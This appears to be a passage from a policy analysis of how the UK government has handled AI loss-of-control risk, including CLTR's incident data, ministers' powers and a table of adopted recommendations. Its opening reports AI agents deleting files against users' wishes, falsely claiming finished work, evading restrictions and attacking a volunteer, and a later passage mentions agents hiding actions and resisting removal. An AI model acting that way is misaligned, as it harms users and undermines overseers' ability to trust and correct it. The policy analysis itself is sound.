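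In typical incidents, AI agents deleted files against their users' wishes, claimed to have finished work they had not done, or got around a restriction. In the highest-scoring case, an agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse, although one agent caused a 13-hour outage at a cloud computing company. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incidents, and they accept that incompetence could explain many of the worst cases.

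They also point out that the harm depends on what people allow an agent to do. An agent that ignores instructions while editing a spreadsheet is a nuisance, but the same behaviour in a power station could be disastrous. This links CETaS's concern about over-trust to CLTR's concern about catastrophe, because an organisation that trusts its agents too much will give them access to important systems.

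### What explains the rise

The Observatory found 65 incidents in the first month of its data and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Some of this probably reflects a general increase in posts about AI. To test this, Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted the posts that passed the first filter, which rose 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction, which rose 1.3-fold. Incidents grew much faster than both, and nearly tripled per filtered post.

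Neither comparison measures how much people were using AI agents. Developers released a series of new agents and agent tools during those five months. If three times as many people let an agent edit their files, incidents could triple even if each agent misbehaved no more often than before. Reporting habits could also have changed. Users who had seen other people's transcripts attract attention might have posted clearer evidence of their own, and more of their posts would then have scored 5.

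In CLTR's study, Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that the rise could come from more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in reporting or a greater tendency to misbehave, but that their method cannot show how much each contributed. To work that out, they would need to know how often agents had the opportunity to scheme and did not.

The Observatory repeated this caution with its summer figures, according to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. CLTR announced on 28 August that it had recorded 306 incidents in July, up from 158 in June, according to Sina's Chinese-language report *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). News reports called this a record, but July's rate of 9.9 incidents a day was almost the same as the 10.0 a day in the month to 12 March. June's rate was only 5.3. If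 CLTR counted the same way throughout, the rate fell by about half in the spring and then returned to its earlier level. InternetUA also reports that a larger share of the recent incidents had serious consequences, which is more worrying than the total.

CLTR wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious loss of control incidents, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn of growing risks* (2026). The companies know how many tasks their agents carry out, so they could work out whether agents are misbehaving in a growing share of tasks or just doing more of them. They could also find incidents that the Observatory is bound to miss because it relies on users' posts, and users can post only about the deceptions they notice.

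## The government's position and what it has adopted

Ministers have mostly defended the existing system. In their view, AI changes many risks at once, because it helps fraudsters, hackers and propagandists and may displace workers over many years. No single worst-case scenario covers all of that, so they put AI in the government's long-term Chronic Risks Analysis (CRA) and look for its effects within other risks. The CRA links AI to cyber attacks, organised crime and the design of biological weapons.

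On ownership, the Cabinet Office argues that the department in charge of a subject has the best "expertise, relationships and levers". In a blackout, for example, whatever its cause, the energy department already knows the network operators and the regulator, while a central AI unit would have to build those contacts from nothing.

Ministers wanted to learn more before they legislated. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the AI minister pointed to research by the AI Security Institute (AISI) and said the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps (Narayan, 2026). Waiting for evidence is sensible for most regulation, since a law written in 2021 would have suited today's AI agents badly. The case for waiting is weaker for emergency powers, because the clearest evidence of a gap there would be an emergency.

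### A slow trend or a possible emergency

The Cabinet Office left AI and the other chronic risks out of the 2023 register, although the government mentioned in the foreword that AI brought opportunities and "a number of risks".

The new process for chronic risks took two years to produce a public document. For each chronic risk in the CRA, officials reviewed the literature, asked academics to challenge their findings, ran workshops on possible futures and mapped which risks make others worse. The AI entry covers biased decisions, tampering with training data, disinformation, child abuse images, cyber attacks, lost jobs and lower tax revenue. It also covers the possibility that progress could outpace safety measures, but it does not discuss people losing control of an AI system. This omission is surprising because the declaration from the UK's 2023 AI summit had already raised problems of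 control.

CLTR has called for risk assessment that looks 15 to 25 years ahead. The CRA partly does this. It suggests that businesses follow a scenario from one year ahead to 20 years and beyond, but its AI entry separates only "short-term" from "longer-term" and gives no dates. The government plans to publish the next edition before the end of this Parliament, which could mean 2029. A four-year gap is tolerable for biodiversity loss but much too long for AI, because ministers were planning for incidents with autonomous agents only 15 months after publishing an analysis that left out loss of control.

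An MP asked in February 2026 whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that AI was a chronic risk and that the science department's own AI risk register already covered such scenarios. But a department's internal register is little help to a hospital or a power company, and the government publishes the *National Risk Register 2026* (UK Government, 2026) for readers like these.

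That edition added seven risks, including interference in elections and other democratic processes, damage to the gas network, and cyber attacks on water companies, data infrastructure and police systems. The Cabinet Office linked the new cyber risks to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI. In this account, AI makes human attackers more dangerous. None of the announced additions is an emergency that starts with an AI system acting on its own.

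The closest is "digital resilience failure", which draws on the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty security update crashed computers around the world. Plans for that event would help with some AI incidents, because hospitals and airports would again have to work without their computers. However, an AI agent might also hide its actions and resist removal, which the CrowdStrike update did not do.

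The government treats climate change as a chronic risk and heatwaves and floods as acute ones. It could likewise use both labels for AI, keeping it in the CRA and adding an acute scenario about AI agents to the register. The government's own description of the danger now fits the acute category. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned in October that a major incident with AI agents could unfold "quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are designed to handle. The scenario's likelihood score would be little better than a guess, but officials already attach a confidence rating to every score and could mark their confidence in this one as low.

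The AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) added to the pressure with a letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November. Burnham read parts of it to a committee of senior MPs the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. AISI believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but stressed that this was highly uncertain. It also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This warning from the government's own experts is hard to reconcile with a register that treats AI mainly as a tool for hackers.

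### Who owns the risk

The government agreed with the spirit of the Lords report but created neither a Chief Risk Officer nor an independent office. In its Resilience Framework of December 2022, the government established the post of Head of Resilience in the Cabinet Office and promised Parliament an annual statement. The Head of Resilience could set standards and give guidance, but departments kept control of their plans and budgets, so the post was much weaker than the one Ord proposed.

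The COBR Directorate of 2025 reunited the resilience and crisis teams, which the government had separated in 2022. This may help officials turn plans into action, but it also exposes long-term work to constant interruption. In the directorate's first year or so, the Cabinet Office dealt with heatwaves, three damaging storms, two terrorist attacks, a meningitis outbreak and a war in the Middle East. Ord had wanted the Chief Risk Officer he proposed to be free of this distraction.

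Outside scrutiny has improved more. In December 2025 the Cabinet Office piloted panels of independent experts, who will examine how well the government has prepared for the largest crises. It also set up a "red team", a group whose job is to find flaws, for its 2026 assessment of 23 emergency capabilities. These checks are useful, but the panels are less independent than the institute Ord proposed, because the Cabinet Office convenes them and they will judge its work. Officials are also reviewing whether the National Security Risk Assessment should use several scenarios for each risk. Any changes will start in 2027, more than five years after the Lords asked for them.

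Responsibility for AI has been less stable. In February the science department received another question, about how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control. Narayan's answer described AISI's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on AI alignment, but no coordinating body. In July the new administration disbanded the department (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). By October Narayan was speaking for the Cabinet Office, and his statement that month did not identify the new owner of the AI risk register. A practical weakness of the lead department model is that a reorganisation can leave people unsure who owns a risk.

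The replacement has far more political weight. Narayan told Parliament that an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, reports directly to the Prime Minister (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Burnham then announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). This seniority should help with the funding problem Letwin described. The Budget provided another £500 million for AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

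The taskforce and committee still differ greatly from a Chief Risk Officer. Both must promote AI as well as guard against it, and neither is independent of ministers. They also depend heavily on one Prime Minister's interest, whereas a permanent official would remain after a change of government. They cover only AI, so several departments would still have to work together on a pandemic that someone designed with AI.

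### What ministers can make companies do

The government announced its largest set of AI security measures on 12 October 2026, but none of them immediately gave ministers a new legal power. Some of the measures were already running. AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and two pilots had used AI to find and address 1,352 security flaws across 18 departments. Narayan extended that work.

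Other measures were plans or ideas. Officials had started working with AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the digital department on how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Ministers were also considering whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could cover loss of control and "near misses". In a near miss, for example, an engineer might stop an agent that is trying to shut down a pumping station. Nobody would be harmed, but other water companies with the same software would want to know.

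The opposition had proposed something similar eight months earlier. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records an amendment from Ben Spencer, a Conservative spokesman, that would have required incident reports to state whether a machine-learning system had failed in a new way, even if someone had prevented the damage.

The government tabled an amendment a week after 12 October to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Consultation and secondary legislation would follow. Critics thought the clause went much further than this. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refused. A developer could fall under the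 law if a British energy company or data centre used its model.

Smith objected that the government had introduced such broad powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, with perhaps one day of real scrutiny. She also warned that regulation could slow British access to foreign models, citing research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Her complaint about scrutiny is strong, since secondary legislation usually gets less attention from Parliament than a bill. Her objection about delays is weaker, because the UK had no general AI law that could explain its 7%.

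On 30 November the bill had still not become law. The government said that day that the bill would bring data centres and managed IT providers under cyber security rules, increase fines and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A 24-hour deadline may still be too slow for the AI emergencies that CLTR has in mind.

CLTR also wants ministers to be able to restrict access to a model, and other campaigners have been at least as active on this issue. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, which the campaign group ControlAI hosts on its website, proposed "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them during an emergency. Peers called for a similar "kill switch" in September, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). Neither the October statement nor the Prime Minister's November announcement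 includes a kill switch.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already lets ministers make temporary regulations if an emergency threatens serious harm and existing law is inadequate. A long blackout would probably qualify, whether a storm or an AI agent caused it. The Cabinet Office considers the Act broadly fit for purpose, although it opened a consultation on it in July 2026. But these powers apply only once an emergency has begun or is about to begin. They would not help officials who see several odd faults and want an AI developer's records to find out whether the faults are connected.

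AISI has the same difficulty with testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Narayan said the government had spent weeks working with AI companies and the US government to "retain access". Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed giving AISI powers of inspection and enforcement in an amendment published by the UK Parliament. Compulsion might reduce the informal cooperation AISI now gets, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. But voluntary access is least reliable when a company has something to hide, because the company can withdraw it.

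### The recommendations and their fate

The table shows the position as of 5 December 2026. "Partly adopted" includes measures that the government has started but not finished. A proposal in a bill that has not passed counts as not adopted.

| Recommendation | Year | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track progress in AI | 2021 | Adopted | AISI has over 100 technical specialists; the original budget was for six experts |
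| Bring technical experts into government | 2021 | Adopted | AISI recruits researchers directly |
| Provide computing power for research | 2021 | Adopted | Public supercomputers for AI in Bristol and Cambridge |
| Fund more AI safety research | 2021 | Adopted | AISI's own research and a fund of up to £27 million |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command | 2021 | Partly adopted | A 2022 promise of human political control over nuclear weapons, which still allows AI in supporting systems |
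| Test AI systems throughout their lifetime | 2021 | Partly adopted | Tests of leading models before release; security pilots in 18 departments |
| Redefine lethal autonomous weapons | 2021 | Not adopted | Ministers later declined to adopt any official definition |
| Appoint a Chief Risk Officer | 2021 | Not adopted | A Head of Resilience with weaker powers |
| Create an independent body to check plans | 2021 | Partly adopted | Expert panels, which the Cabinet Office convenes |
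| Assess risks further ahead | 2021 onwards | Partly adopted | Five years for accidents and natural hazards; a separate analysis of chronic risks |
| Audit models before release | 2023 | Partly adopted | AISI tests them if companies agree |
| Register or license AI developers | 2023 | Not adopted | No such scheme in law |
| Keep autonomous agents out of critical functions | 2023 | Unknown | No general ban announced; operators' own rules are often confidential |
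| Make companies report AI incidents | 2025 | Not adopted | Ministers are considering it through the cyber bill |
| Create emergency powers over AI companies | 2025 | Not adopted | The October amendment covers inspection and testing, but the bill has not passed |
| Publish a national AI security strategy | 2025 | Not adopted | The October measures and a cyber plan due on 9 December cover parts of it |
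| Monitor loss of control incidents | 2026 | Partly adopted | AISI funds CLTR's Observatory; companies have no duty to contribute |
| Prepare graduated responses to loss of control | 2026 | Partly adopted | Officials are drawing up plans for incidents with AI agents |

The government has fully adopted four measures from 2021, all of which give it more expertise or pay for research. It has been much slower to accept measures that would let officials overrule ministers or let ministers give orders to companies. Cost does not explain this, since the computing power cost far more than the Chief Risk Officer's office would have.

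### How much the advocates changed

Staff moves are good evidence that the advocates had some influence. Jade Leung, who helped write the AI section of *Future Proof* and sat on CLTR's board, became AISI's chief technology officer and later the Prime Minister's AI adviser. AISI also funds the Observatory, so officials value at least some of CLTR's work. In September 2021, three months after *Future Proof* appeared, the National AI Strategy said the government took the long-term risk of unaligned general AI seriously. *Future Proof* had asked for action in that strategy, but other researchers had been making the same argument to ministers for years.

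The timing of the larger changes suggests causes other than think tank advocacy. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the following April ministers announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models, which later became AISI. CETaS and CLTR published their joint paper in August 2023, too late to have prompted the taskforce. Governments that had never dealt with CLTR were also reacting to the technology, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

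Most of the reform of risk planning is due to Covid-19. In July 2024 the public inquiry recommended red teams, several scenarios for each risk and stronger Cabinet Office leadership. The government says its improvements to crisis response are partly an answer to the inquiry. CLTR had asked for some of the same things earlier, but ministers can ignore a think tank much more easily than a statutory inquiry.

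Explaining his change of mind in 2026, Burnham told MPs that his announcement came from conversations with AISI, the leaders of AI companies and other heads of government. He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He was speaking days after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he believed was AI-assisted. He did not mention CLTR or CETaS in that explanation, although people who once worked with CLTR may have shaped AISI's advice.

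The government passed over the advocates' most distinctive ideas (the Chief Risk Officer, the eight departmental units and the endowed institute) and adopted measures that many other people also wanted, which suggests that the advocates were not decisive. The October work on AI agents resembles what CLTR had proposed over the previous 13 months, but by then RAND, ControlAI, the Conservatives and several peers were asking for related things. The advocates probably sped up and improved some changes by supplying experts and detailed proposals, but there is little sign that they persuaded ministers to do anything major that events were not already pushing them towards.

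Their access has also drawn suspicion. Before the 2023 summit, critics of Rishi Sunak's government complained that groups funded by effective altruists were steering its attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms such as discrimination. Jaan Tallinn, who funds CLTR through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic. CLTR says it is independent and non-partisan. It has also called for reporting duties and emergency powers over AI companies, which an investor trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to want.

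AISI's funding of the Observatory is more awkward, because the Observatory's figures support CLTR's argument for more government work on loss of control, and AISI would do much of that work. CLTR published its method and the limits of its data, so outsiders can at least check the analysis.
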